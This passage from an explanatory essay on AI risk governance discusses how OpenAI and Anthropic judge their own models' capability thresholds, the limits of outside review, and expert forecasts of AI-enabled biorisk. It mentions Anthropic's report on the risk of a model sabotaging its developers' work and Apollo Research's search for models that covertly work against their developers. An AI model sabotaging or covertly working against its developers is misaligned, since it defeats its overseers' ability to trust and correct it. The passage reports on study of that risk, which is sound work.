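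The developers themselves give roughly this reply. In December 2025, OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In August, OpenAI's doubt about Astra was enough for it to pause internal work that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. It tested Astra for three more weeks before claiming that the model had reached Critical.

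The critics are right, however, that a precautionary classification is evidence that a company was unsure. Anyone who counts each one as a demonstrated ability will overestimate what models can do.

Anthropic has admitted to similar doubts about a different threshold, for automating AI research. In February 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its developers' work.

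### Developers judging their own models

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Everyone in this process belongs to the company that wants to sell the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, also notes that the framework doesn't discuss the capability tests in any detail. The company can therefore choose what counts as evidence after seeing a model's results.

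*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies disbanding it.

Self-assessment can also fail without bad intent. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering. Outsiders learned of the problem only because Anthropic chose to report it. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

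The developers reply that they are allowing outside scrutiny. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can now request external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire "deep access" to its internal models and systems.

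That is an improvement, but none of the four organizations has been assigned to check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models during training.

Chan and colleagues also observe that developers and policymakers lack clear boundaries that they agree on and apply consistently. For example, nobody can say whether Critical in biology is a higher or lower threshold than CB-2, because the two definitions use different criteria.

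OpenAI has since proposed that companies share capability limits and prove that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding one. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity presumably also doesn't capture what a model gains from its harness, which made a large difference in the ARC-AGI-3 games. For now, outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code.

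### What experts forecast

Measuring a model's capabilities, even perfectly, doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters to estimate this. The main question was the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people.

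The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.5% when the researchers asked the experts to assume that a language model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell to 0.4% when the experts also assumed safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

If each risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be about 3% at the lowest estimate, 14% at the highest and 4% with the safeguards. The experts therefore thought most of the added risk was preventable.

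The fivefold increase is a forecast and doesn't measure the effect of the model itself. A world with such a capable model would probably differ in other ways, such as having better laboratory automation, and some experts may have taken those differences into account. The forecast's condition is also about how well a model answers questions, and the uplift trials found that a model's test score poorly predicts what its users achieve.

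Most of the experts expected that models would not match the virologists until after 2030. Further testing suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025. This counts against their forecasts of AI progress, but it doesn't show whether they were wrong about the danger. They might have estimated a lower risk if they had known that models would match the virologists so soon, or a higher one if they had expected much better models to follow.

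In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that their models could give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. They also warn that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

Ten years without such an epidemic would barely help anyone tell which estimate was right, because the chance of going that long without one is 86% if the true risk is 1.5% a year and 97% if it is 0.3%.
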